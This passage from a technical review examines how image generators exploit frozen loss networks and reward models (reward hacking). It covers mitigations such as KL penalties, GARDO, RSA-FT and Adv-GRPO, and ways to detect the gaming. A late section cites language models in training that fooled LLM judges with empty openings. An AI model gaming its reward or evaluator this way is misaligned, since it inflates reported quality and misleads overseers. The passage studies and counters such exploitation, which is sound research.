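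$$q'_k=(1-p)\,q_k+\frac p4 .$$

At $p=1$, each orientation makes up a quarter of the images whatever the generator does. The discriminator therefore can't distinguish upright images from sideways ones, and the generator can produce either. At any lower $p$, the distorted real and generated sets match only if the generator's images are upright too.

But the signal gets weaker as $p$ rises. If the generator turns 10% of its images sideways, then at $p=0.8$, 38% of generated images and 40% of real ones are upright after augmentation. The 10-point difference has shrunk to two points, and at $p=0.95$ it would be half a point. In the experiments, generated images always had the right orientation when $p$ was below about 0.85. Above that, the generator sometimes settled on a wrong orientation, although in theory any $p$ below 1 should work. The researchers recommend staying below 0.8. Some other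 augmentations, such as a certain kind of random scaling, did not leak at any $p$.

The best strength depends on the amount of data. With 2,000 images, strong augmentation worked best and most of the benefit came from flips, rotations, shifts and other geometric changes. With 140,000 images (the full set and its mirror images), every kind of augmentation made the results worse. Karras and colleagues therefore adjust $p$ during training using

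$$r=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{sign}(D(x))\big],$$

averaged over recent training images. In their notation, a positive score means that the discriminator classes an image as real. They raise $p$ when $r$ is above 0.6, which corresponds to 80% of real images scoring positive, and lower it when $r$ is below. With this method, called adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), a few thousand images often gave results as good as StyleGAN2's with ten times as many. But there are limits: with 2,000 images, $p$ rose almost to 1, and FID began to worsen once it passed about 0.5.

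ADA's control scheme also works without distorting images. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) describes APA, which labels some generated images as real to keep the discriminator from becoming overconfident. This avoids the kind of leak described here, but gives the discriminator some wrong labels.

### What frozen features leave out

Another way to stop a discriminator from relying on accidental cues is to give it features from a network trained for some other purpose. Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, passed real and generated images through a frozen classifier and trained small discriminators on its features:

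$$\min_G\max_{\{D_l\}}\sum_l\Big(\mathbb E_x\big[\log D_l(P_l(x))\big]+\mathbb E_z\big[\log\big(1-D_l(P_l(G(z)))\big)\big]\Big)$$

$P_l$ denotes the features from layer $l$ of the frozen network, and the discriminator $D_l$ estimates the probability that they come from a real image. Sauer and colleagues proved that if the discriminators are optimal, the generator's loss is lowest exactly when real and generated images have the same distribution of features at every layer used. Any difference between real and generated images that the frozen network discards has no effect on the loss.

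Resizing, for example, can remove fine detail before an image reaches the discriminator. Many frozen networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which can show at most 112 light-dark cycles across. Shrinking a 512-pixel image to this size with a proper filter removes all detail finer than about 0.22 cycles per pixel. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* counts everything above 0.25 as high frequency, so a discriminator working at 224 pixels would receive none of the fine detail the study aimed to restore. The study's discriminator therefore receives images at 504 pixels.

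A discriminator may also fail to use features that the frozen network does provide. Sauer and colleagues trained separate discriminators on four layers of an EfficientNet classifier, numbered from shallow to deep, and compared the results with those of an ordinary discriminator trained on pixels. The table gives FID as a multiple of the ordinary discriminator's, so values above 1 are worse.

| Layers used | Unmixed features | Channels mixed | Channels and scales mixed |
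|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 4 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 4 only | 5.08 | – | – |

With unmixed features, adding the deeper layers made the results worse. When the discriminator used only layer 4, the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, even when measured in layer 4's own features, was 2.79 times that of the pixel discriminator. The discriminator had access to those features, so missing information can't explain this result. The researchers suggest that it relied on a few of them and ignored the rest.

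The remedy was to mix the features using random weights that stay fixed during training. Each channel the discriminator receives then combines many features, which makes it harder for the discriminator to rely on a few. Mixing across layers as well gave the best results and made the deeper layers useful. Earlier, *Stabilizing GAN Training with Multiple Random Projections* (2017) applied the idea to pixels. It trained the generator to fool many discriminators at once, each receiving a different random projection of the image.

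Random mixing can't restore information that the frozen network has lost. Using shallow layers, which retain most of the image, is a better option than adding a discriminator on the original pixels, which worsened the results every time Sauer and colleagues tried it. They also found that augmenting the discriminator's inputs consistently helped, so frozen features did not replace augmentation.

FID depended heavily on the choice of frozen network, ranging from 1.65 with a small EfficientNet to 12.38 with a large transformer. As with the perceptual losses described earlier, it was unrelated to the network's ImageNet accuracy. The researchers avoided Inception networks because FID is computed with one.

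### A perceptual loss against a frozen-feature discriminator

*Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (September 2026) compares the two ways of using frozen features. The researchers trained DeCo, an already trained text-to-image model that generates pixels directly, for another 30,000 steps. One run added a perceptual loss based on LPIPS and DINO features. Others added a discriminator with small trained heads on four layers of a frozen DINOv2. The main version of this discriminator also received the image's caption.

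The table includes another control, a sharpening filter applied to the output of the model trained without either addition. CMMD compares real and generated images by their CLIP features, and patch FID applies FID to small parts of the image. DPG measures how well images follow their prompts. TOPIQ and MANIQA are networks that rate image quality without a reference image.

| Version of DeCo | FID | Patch FID | CMMD | DPG | TOPIQ | MANIQA |
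|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training only | 33.27 | 27.91 | 0.836 | 81.6 | 0.711 | 0.636 |
| Sharpening filter | 32.3 | – | – | – | 0.691 | 0.669 |
| Perceptual loss | 34.14 | 28.64 | 0.826 | 81.4 | 0.749 | 0.661 |
| DINOv2 discriminator | 31.02 | 26.70 | 0.825 | 83.4 | 0.787 | 0.729 |
| DINOv2 discriminator, ten times the weight | 30.73 | 28.97 | 0.866 | 82.9 | 0.804 | 0.749 |
| DINOv2 discriminator with captions | 28.59 | 24.38 | 0.736 | 83.3 | 0.768 | 0.712 |

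The perceptual loss raised both quality ratings but worsened FID and, very slightly, prompt alignment. CMMD improved a little, so the damage was modest and did not appear in every metric. The evidence of worse prompt alignment is stronger for a second model, PixelGen. Further training with the perceptual loss lowered its DPG score from 79.4 to 77.8, while training with a discriminator raised it to 80.8.

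The perceptual loss also made colours duller and reduced contrast by about an eighth, while the discriminator left contrast almost unchanged. One possible reason is the averaging described earlier. When a noisy input fits many photographs, the prediction with the lowest expected perceptual loss is a compromise between them, which tends to be grey. With a discriminator, any one of the possibilities can score well if it looks real. This result does not contradict the earlier gains from perceptual losses, which came from using the loss throughout training rather than adding it to a finished model.

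The quality ratings are weak evidence here. Real photographs score only 0.57 on TOPIQ, lower than any version of DeCo, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean a more realistic image. The sharpening filter alone raised the MANIQA score more than the perceptual loss did.

The discriminator's gain in FID is more convincing, because the filter added a similar amount of fine detail but achieved only about a fifth of the gain. Discriminators trained from scratch on pixels left FID between 32.5 and 33.5, so the pretrained features seem to matter. But the main version of the discriminator used captions, and the perceptual loss did not. Without captions, and with the discriminator active over the same range of noise levels, FID was 31.20, so more than half of the gain depends on the captions.

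None of the metrics in the table uses DINOv2, so the discriminator was not scored on its own features, though its features could still overlap with those a metric uses. Among discriminators without captions and with the same settings, one built on SigLIP had a better CMMD (0.785) than those built on DINO networks (0.816 or more), possibly because CMMD uses CLIP, which, like SigLIP, learned from images paired with text. The SigLIP discriminator also had a slightly better FID, so it may just have been a better discriminator.

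The overlap is clearer in the test for memorisation, which used DINOv2 to compare each generated image with the training images. The average similarity to the nearest training image was 0.586 both with and without the discriminator. But the training loss also used DINOv2 twice, in the discriminator and in a term that aligns the model's internal features with those of DINOv2, so a different network would have made the test more independent.

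Giving the discriminator ten times the weight produced the highest quality ratings in the table but made patch FID and CMMD worse than using no discriminator. Wang and Chen (2026) likewise warn in *Accelerating Diffusion Decoders via Multi-Scale Sampling and One-Step Distillation* that a small change in the weight of an adversarial or perceptual term can turn over-smoothed images into noisy ones. They still use both terms to train their own fast decoder.

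## Reward models as losses for image generators

While a discriminator scores how real an image looks, a reward model predicts how people would rate it, usually after training on pairs of images in which someone picked the better one. Two common reward models, HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on such choices. ImageReward builds on BLIP, a similar network for images and text. Developers also train generators on narrower checks, such as whether an object detector finds the objects in the prompt or whether text-reading software (OCR) can read the requested words in the picture.

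Text-to-image training with a reward has no target image, so the designer can't add the pixel term that prevented the worst failures of perceptual losses. The reward itself doesn't keep the generator near the kinds of images that people rated, and the reward model's predictions are least reliable far from those images. The generator can then raise its score without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

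### Backpropagating the score

If the reward model $r$ is differentiable, a designer can train the generator directly on its score:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{c,z}\big[r(g_\theta(z,c),c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $z$ is the starting noise. Apart from the sign, this is an ordinary composite loss. The training signal reaches the generator through the reward model's gradient with respect to the image.

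A diffusion model may take 50 steps to produce an image, and backpropagating through all of them takes a lot of memory. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, describe several ways to shorten this computation. DRaFT backpropagates through only the last $K$ steps and runs the earlier ones without recording them. Kim and Sim used $K=1$. The final step works on an almost finished image, so its gradient probably concerns fine detail more than composition, although the network uses the same weights at every step.

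ReFL stops at a random point in the last quarter of the process and jumps straight to an estimate of the finished image:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The formula subtracts the network's noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ from the noisy image $x_t$, and the division restores the original scale. Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the image's variance that remains at step $t$. Staying in the last quarter of the process avoids most of the blur of one-step predictions, much as the noise limit did for perceptual losses. AlignProp and DRTune reach earlier steps. AlignProp draws $K$ at random from the whole process, while DRTune records one step in ten, then makes the same kind of jump as ReFL.

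### Training from the score alone

Reinforcement learning needs only the score, so the reward can be any program that returns a number. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) credits Flow-GRPO with the first successful application of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language models, to image generation. The paper counts more than 200 papers on Flow-GRPO and its descendants since mid-2025.

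GRPO compares several outputs for the same prompt, but many current image generators follow a fixed path from noise to image, which leaves little variety to compare. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at each step. It generates a group of $G$ images, scores each one, and computes how far each score $r_i$ lies from the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

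Training then makes the random steps that produced images with positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. A limit on how much any step's probability can change keeps each update small. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval from 63% to 95% and text accuracy in images from 59% to 92%.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a problem because it removes information about how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.799, 0.800 and 0.801 give the same three values of $A_i$ as scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If a group's images are about equally good, training responds to the reward model's noise as strongly as it would to a real difference in quality.

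### Whether direct gradients make exploitation easier

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, report a hypothesis from earlier work that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward's gradient. There is something to this, but training on scores doesn't avoid that gradient altogether. Suppose the generator's output is an image $\mu$ plus Gaussian noise $\sigma n$. Then

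$$\nabla_\mu\,\mathbb E_n\big[r(\mu+\sigma n)\big]=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E_n\big[r(\mu+\sigma n)\,n\big].$$

The right side of the equation uses only scores, and it equals the gradient of the reward averaged over noisy versions of the image. Score-only training therefore follows the gradient of a smoothed reward, in which patterns that raise the reward only at one exact setting of the pixels tend to average out. In a real diffusion model, later steps partly remove the noise added at earlier ones, so the equation is only a guide.

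The estimate is also very imprecise. For a linear reward on the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image, the cosine between the true gradient and an estimate from a group of 24 images is about 0.013, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Backpropagation gives the exact direction from a single image. Over 2,000 groups the cosine would rise to about 0.49, but only if the same direction raised the score for every image. Score-only training should therefore have trouble finding faint patterns specific to one image, and much less trouble finding a general bias, such as a preference for saturated colours.

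A reward model's general biases are enough to cause serious reward hacking. In *GARDO* (2025), He, Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on an OCR reward. The score rose from 0.58 to 0.93 in 600 steps, but the images became noisy and their backgrounds blurred. But training directly on a reward model's gradients doesn't always lower other scores. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS with ReFL, and its PickScore and ImageReward also rose.

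None of this tests the hypothesis directly. A direct test would require training the same generator on the same reward by both routes until the scores match, then having people judge the images. The hypothesis seems most plausible for faint exploits, since the score alone is evidently enough to produce broad, visible ones.

### Artifacts under four reward settings

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images. They tried four reward settings: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model (ORM) fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps.

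Training with HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and that run's metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training with Grounding DINO and ORM produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Images from all four settings had structural faults, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether reward models penalise such faults, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had artifacts. A reward model was right if it gave the clean image the higher score, and a tie counted as half a correct answer. In the table, DeQA and UnifiedReward are vision-language models that rate images, and Aesthetic Score is a small network on top of CLIP's features.

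| Reward model | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

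Guessing on 202 pairs would give 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.035. HPS and DeQA are therefore no better than guessing on these pairs. MANIQA is about three standard errors below 0.5, so it seems to give higher scores to the images with artifacts.

Grounding DINO and ORM scored low for a different reason: they gave most pairs identical scores. When Grounding DINO did separate two images, it was right 46 times out of 59. Ties don't push the generator toward artifacts, as wrong preferences do, but they don't push it away from them either.

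ArtifactReward is the researchers' own addition. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question over several rounds, using images misjudged under the current wording. It needed only about 200 labelled images. If any of these images were also in the 202 pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is too high.

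Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the four settings. GPT-4o scored the results on the WISE benchmark. The table gives scores without and with the added reward.

| Reward | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetic, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetic, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.4515 → 0.5760 | 0.6115 → 0.5470 | 0.4745 → 0.6605 | 0.6530 → 0.5815 |
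| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 → 0.5550 | 0.4395 → 0.5065 | 0.5170 → 0.6295 | 0.5435 → 0.5465 |
| ORM | 0.4750 → 0.5600 | 0.5060 → 0.5095 | 0.5800 → 0.6355 | 0.5975 → 0.5840 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.4805 → 0.5765 | 0.5960 → 0.5210 | 0.5697 → 0.6470 | 0.6755 → 0.5880 |

Realism rose in every case. With HPS on the smaller model, it rose from 0.4515 to 0.5760, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.6115 to 0.5470. The researchers attribute the drops in aesthetic score to less exaggerated colour, which fits the pattern, since the large drops all occurred in settings that included HPS.

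Hong and colleagues call the artifacts a universal form of reward hacking. Their own results give rather thin evidence of this for the smaller model, which became more realistic with every reward, even without ArtifactReward. Many of its artifacts may be faults that it already had and that the rewards failed to remove. The larger model trained on HPS is a much clearer case of hacking. Its aesthetic score rose by 0.10, while realism fell by 0.07 and consistency with the prompt by 0.02.

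GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL are both vision-language models given similar questions about realism, so they may share some errors. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, whose judges were fine-tuned to rate generated images. The perception score for the 1B model rose from 0.4240 to 0.4464 with HPS, and only from 0.4482 to 0.4494 with HPS and Grounding DINO. ArtifactReward is also a frozen loss network, so a longer training run could exploit its errors too.

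### Sharp rewards and flattened ones

Kim and Sim treat reward hacking as a kind of adversarial attack on the reward model. A robust reward model would deal with the cause, as robust classifiers did for guidance, but they consider training one impractical because it would take a larger network and more human labels. They leave the reward model alone and try to keep the generator away from images where its score is steep. Their measure of steepness, called reward sharpness, is the largest drop in the score within a small distance $\rho$ of an image:

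$$S=\mathbb E_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Big]\approx\rho\,\mathbb E_x\|\nabla_x r(x)\|$$

For small $\rho$, sharpness is roughly the average length of the reward's gradient. In practice, the drop is estimated with one step against the gradient.

They tracked the reward's sharpness while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS with DRaFT, and compared it with scores from two preference models not used in training. Sharper rewards went with lower scores from both PickScore (correlation −0.802) and ImageReward (−0.669). However, the measurements come from a single training set-up. Sharpness and image quality can both drift during training, which would make them correlate even if neither affected the other. PickScore also shares its CLIP origins with HPS, which makes it a less independent check.

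The algorithm, RSA-FT, looks for the worst small change to the image and to the generator's weights. At each training step it generates an image $x_0$ and computes

$$\delta=-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{x_0}r}{\|\nabla_{x_0}r\|},\qquad \epsilon=-\rho_w\,\frac{\nabla_\theta r}{\|\nabla_\theta r\|}.$$

It then generates the image again with weights $\theta+\epsilon$, adds $\delta$ to it, and updates $\theta$ to raise the score of the result:

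$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[r\big(x_0(\theta+\epsilon)+\delta,\,c\big)\big]$$

Training treats $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ as constants. For small $\rho$, the gradient at the changed image is approximately the gradient of $r-\rho\|\nabla r\|$, which in effect penalises the generator for images where the reward is steep. Unlike gradient penalties in GANs, which flatten the discriminator, this leaves the reward model unchanged and moves the generator towards images around which the reward model is already flatter. The change to the weights comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a general method that favours solutions whose score stays good under small changes to the network.

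The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPS test prompts, without and with RSA-FT. All methods trained on HPS.

| Method | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.903 |
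| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

The paper gives two different ImageReward figures for ReFL with RSA-FT (0.903 and 0.932) and two for DRTune (1.452 and 0.903). The correct figure for DRTune is probably 0.903, since it appears in both the text and the ablation study.

Every score rose with RSA-FT, including HPS, the training reward. A method that only blocked exploits would probably make the training reward rise more slowly. RSA-FT made it rise faster, so it also seems to be a better optimiser, which may explain part of the gain in the other scores. This ambiguity is clearest with AlignProp, where the ordinary run barely raised HPS. Comparing runs at the same HPS would separate the effect of better optimisation from that of blocking exploits.

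The change to the image is also puzzlingly small. The best value of $\rho$ was 0.01. If that is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, as in the formula, and pixel values run from 0 to 1, each value in a 512-pixel image typically changes by about 0.003 of a brightness level. Yet changing only the image, not the weights, raised AlignProp's HPS from 25.12 to 30.98 in the ablation. Either the reward is extremely sharp or the implementation scales the change differently.

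The gains varied with the generator. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, RSA-FT added 1.45 points of HPS to ReFL and 1.38 to DRTune, more than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On Stable Diffusion 3, most of the gains were smaller. Reward training had slightly lowered PickScore, from 22.40 to 22.37 with ReFL and 22.33 with DRTune, and RSA-FT raised both to 22.41. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but they consider this study supporting evidence and too small for definitive conclusions, so the evidence for RSA-FT comes mainly from other reward models.

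### Keeping the generator near its starting point

The usual remedy for reward hacking constrains the generator instead of the reward. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the generator's distribution of images $p_\theta$ has moved from the original one, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best solution has a simple form:

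$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose an exploit scores 0.1 more than a good image, but the original model was 1,000 times less likely to produce it. With a penalty weight of $\beta=0.04$, the trained generator still produces the good image about 80 times as often as the exploit. At $\beta=0.01$, it produces the exploit about 22 times as often as the good image. Whether the penalty is strong enough to suppress an exploit therefore depends on how much the exploit raises the score.

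*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that a KL penalty mainly slows reward hacking. Once runs with and without the penalty reached comparable rewards, their images showed qualitatively similar faults. The penalty can still help by keeping training from reaching that point, but the final reward is then lower.

That trade-off is visible in He and colleagues' results. They propose GARDO, which applies the KL penalty only to images whose score looks suspicious. It ranks each image against the rest of the batch, once by the training reward and once by each of $K$ other reward models:

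$$U(x)=w\big(r(x)\big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K w\big(\hat r_k(x)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats. $U$ is high when the training reward ranks an image far above where the other models rank it. Penalising only the images with the highest $U$, about 10% of them, was enough in these experiments. GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator, so that the penalty doesn't hold training back indefinitely. It gives extra credit to good images that differ from others in their group.

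The table compares the methods on two rewards. He and colleagues used Aesthetic Score and ImageReward to compute $U$, so those are not independent checks on GARDO. PickScore and HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, were not used in its training. The original model scored 0.58 on OCR and 0.63 on GenEval.

| Reward and method | Training reward | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
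| OCR, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.15 |
| OCR, KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| OCR, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The ordinary KL penalty gave the best HPSv3 and PickScore on both tasks, but its training reward was much lower. GARDO nearly matched the reward of the unrestricted runs and avoided most of their damage. So runs can reach similar rewards with very different amounts of hacking, at least when the penalty is selective. GARDO still ended below the original model on HPSv3 and PickScore on GenEval. On OCR, it had also fallen below the original by step 1,400, with an HPSv3 of 9.51.

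The KL runs also left out the division by the standard deviation. Removing that division by itself raised HPSv3 only from 8.11 to 8.32 on OCR and from 6.73 to 6.91 on GenEval, so the KL penalty accounts for nearly all of the difference.

GARDO can detect an exploit only when the reward models disagree on it. Aesthetic Score, one of its two checks, scored the image with artifacts higher in 118 of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs, so it could easily miss malformed hands and rackets.

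### Several rewards at once

A designer can also train on a weighted sum of rewards. An exploit that raises one reward then increases the total only if it doesn't lower the others by more, after weighting. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the generator drew the right objects but often left out the background. Adding HPS brought back richer scenes. It also reduced and delayed reward hacking, but shortcuts could still take over with enough training, so the researchers also recommend stopping early.

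Summing rewards does not protect against faults that all of them miss, which is probably why Hong and colleagues still found artifacts when they used HPS and Grounding DINO together. It also slows progress on each reward. With CLIP, HPS and GenEval weighted equally, Liang and colleagues' version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.924 on GenEval, compared with 0.976 when GenEval was the only reward. HPS reached 0.313 instead of 0.364. He and colleagues found that adding small amounts of Aesthetic Score and ImageReward to an OCR reward made OCR training much slower. The gate that He and colleagues use relies on the same two models, but only to decide where the penalty applies, so the generator never trains to raise those models' scores.

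### Retraining the reward model

KL penalties and extra rewards leave the original reward model's errors in place. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, correct them during training. Their method, Adv-GRPO, compares the generator's images with reference images for the same prompts. Whenever the generator's images have the higher average score, it takes this as a sign of hacking and retrains the reward model $R_\phi$ to tell them apart:

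$$\min_\phi\ -\mathbb E_{x_r}\big[\log R_\phi(x_r)\big]-\mathbb E_{x_g}\big[\log\big(1-R_\phi(x_g)\big)\big]$$

The loss is lower when the reference images $x_r$ score high and the generated images $x_g$ score low, as in a discriminator's loss. Adv-GRPO is therefore close to a GAN whose discriminator starts out as a model of human preferences and whose generator learns only from the discriminator's scores. Mao and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of PickScore's image network.

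Starting from Stable Diffusion 3, which has a PickScore of 21.70, Adv-GRPO reached 22.78 and Flow-GRPO 22.82. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached only 21.84, and training on PickScore and OCR together gave 21.60, slightly below the original model. Twelve expert raters preferred Adv-GRPO to Flow-GRPO on image quality in 70% of comparisons. Since the two had almost the same PickScore, this is unusually good evidence that Adv-GRPO does less reward hacking at a given reward. But the raters still rated its image quality below the original model's, so retraining had not completely removed PickScore's bias.

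Mao and colleagues achieved the method's other well-known figure, an 85.3% win rate on aesthetics with the OCR reward, by adding a second, fixed reward for CLIP similarity to a reference image. They did not retrain the OCR reward because OCR software gives no gradient to train it with.

They also dropped the preference model and trained a small head on frozen DINOv2 features to separate reference images from generated ones. This version beat the original model on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons, and also beat it on quality and on matching the prompt. Compared with Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore, it won 93.5% of comparisons on quality.

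Some of Adv-GRPO's success may come from its reference images, which Mao and colleagues generated with Qwen-Image, another text-to-image model. The other methods lack this source of information. But raters preferred the DINOv2 version to direct fine-tuning on reference images more than 70% of the time, on both aesthetics and quality. The reward model can only learn to reward what the references contain, so any faults typical of Qwen-Image become part of the target.

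### The same problem in language models

FAR AI made a general version of this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for training safe AI rely on helper models, such as reward models, to score a main model. If those helpers remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, training will push the main model to exploit them. Later work on language models largely supports this, but also suggests that the problem can be reduced. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that language models used to mark answers often accepted a lone colon, or an opening phrase with no solution after it. The problem became apparent when a model in training began to produce such openings instead of answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to find poor answers that large reward models scored highly, and retraining on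 those answers made later training more stable. On tasks such as mathematics, a program can often check a language model's answer, so no reward model is needed. Programs can check few of the qualities people want in an image, and Liu and colleagues consider reward models for images more susceptible to hacking.

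## How to detect exploitation

A generator's loss curve can look the same whether its outputs improve or it exploits the loss network. Count scores so that higher is better, and write the loss network's score $s$ for a set of outputs as their real quality $q$ plus an error $e$. A held-out judge, which is a metric, network or person whose score played no part in training, has a different error $e'$. If both scores use the same scale, they change between two checkpoints by

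$$\Delta s=\Delta q+\Delta e,\qquad \Delta s'=\Delta q+\Delta e'.$$

If $s$ rises and $s'$ does not, the gain probably came from the loss network's errors. But two networks with similar features or training data can share errors, so an exploit can raise both scores without improving quality.

### Lowering FID without better images

FID is the usual held-out metric for images, but its features come from the layer just before Inception-v3's scores for the ImageNet classes. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of generated portraits affect FID most. ImageNet has no class for faces or people, and the maps mostly highlighted areas outside the face, such as bow ties and seat belts.

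The researchers then lowered FID without changing any images. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, gave each a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimise FID. They drew 50,000 of these images, using the weights as probabilities, and measured the Fréchet distance between the drawn images and real faces with four networks.

| Network that supplies the features | Random images | Reweighted images | Change |
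|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

Reweighting the images cut FID by two thirds, which would normally count as a breakthrough, even though the images with the largest weights had visible artifacts about as often as those with the smallest. The distance measured with ResNet-50 fell by more than half as much, although ResNet-50 has a different architecture from Inception-v3 and wasn't used in the reweighting. Both networks were trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so a different architecture alone doesn't make a network an independent check. SwAV was never trained to classify ImageNet, and CLIP was trained on captions. The CLIP distance can detect real improvements, since it fell by about 40% in another comparison where the images did look better.

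Ordinary training can distort FID in a similar way. Sauer and colleagues' projected GANs used an EfficientNet instead of an Inception network, but both had been trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared a projected GAN with StyleGAN2 at roughly equal FID and found that the projected GAN's faces were more distorted and its CLIP distance was significantly higher.

They still consider FID dependable for tracking a training run or comparing small changes in settings. FID is more likely to mislead when two models differ in architecture or training method, especially if only one was trained with the help of a network trained on ImageNet.

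### Dropping LPIPS from consistency models

LPIPS, like FID, relies on classifiers trained on ImageNet, so a generator trained with LPIPS might get a better FID than its image quality warrants. This possibility affected the design of consistency models, which turn noise into an image in one step. During training, a consistency model receives the same image at two neighbouring noise levels and learns to give matching outputs, so the designer has to choose how to measure the distance between the outputs. In *Consistency Models* (2023), LPIPS worked much better than absolute or squared pixel differences when the model learned from an existing diffusion model.

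Song and Dhariwal (2023), in *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models*, nevertheless dropped LPIPS, because of the possible bias in FID and the cost of running another network. They replaced it with the pseudo-Huber loss, a formula applied directly to the pixels:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\|x-y\|_2^2+c^2}-c$$

The Pseudo-Huber loss grows with the square of the difference when the difference is much smaller than $c$, and in proportion to the difference when it is much larger. For CIFAR-10 images, $c$ is about 0.03. The new consistency models reached a one-step FID of 2.51 on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, about 3.5 and 4 times better than earlier consistency models trained without a diffusion model.

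Models can evidently reach a good FID without LPIPS. But this doesn't prove that LPIPS inflated the earlier scores, because Song and Dhariwal also changed the noise schedule, the dropout and several other settings. With only a few of these changes, squared pixel distance matched the original LPIPS version, so part of LPIPS's early advantage came from settings that suited pixel distances badly. To measure the bias, a designer could train otherwise identical models with and without LPIPS and compare them by FID and a CLIP distance.

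### A speech enhancer with a high score and poor sound

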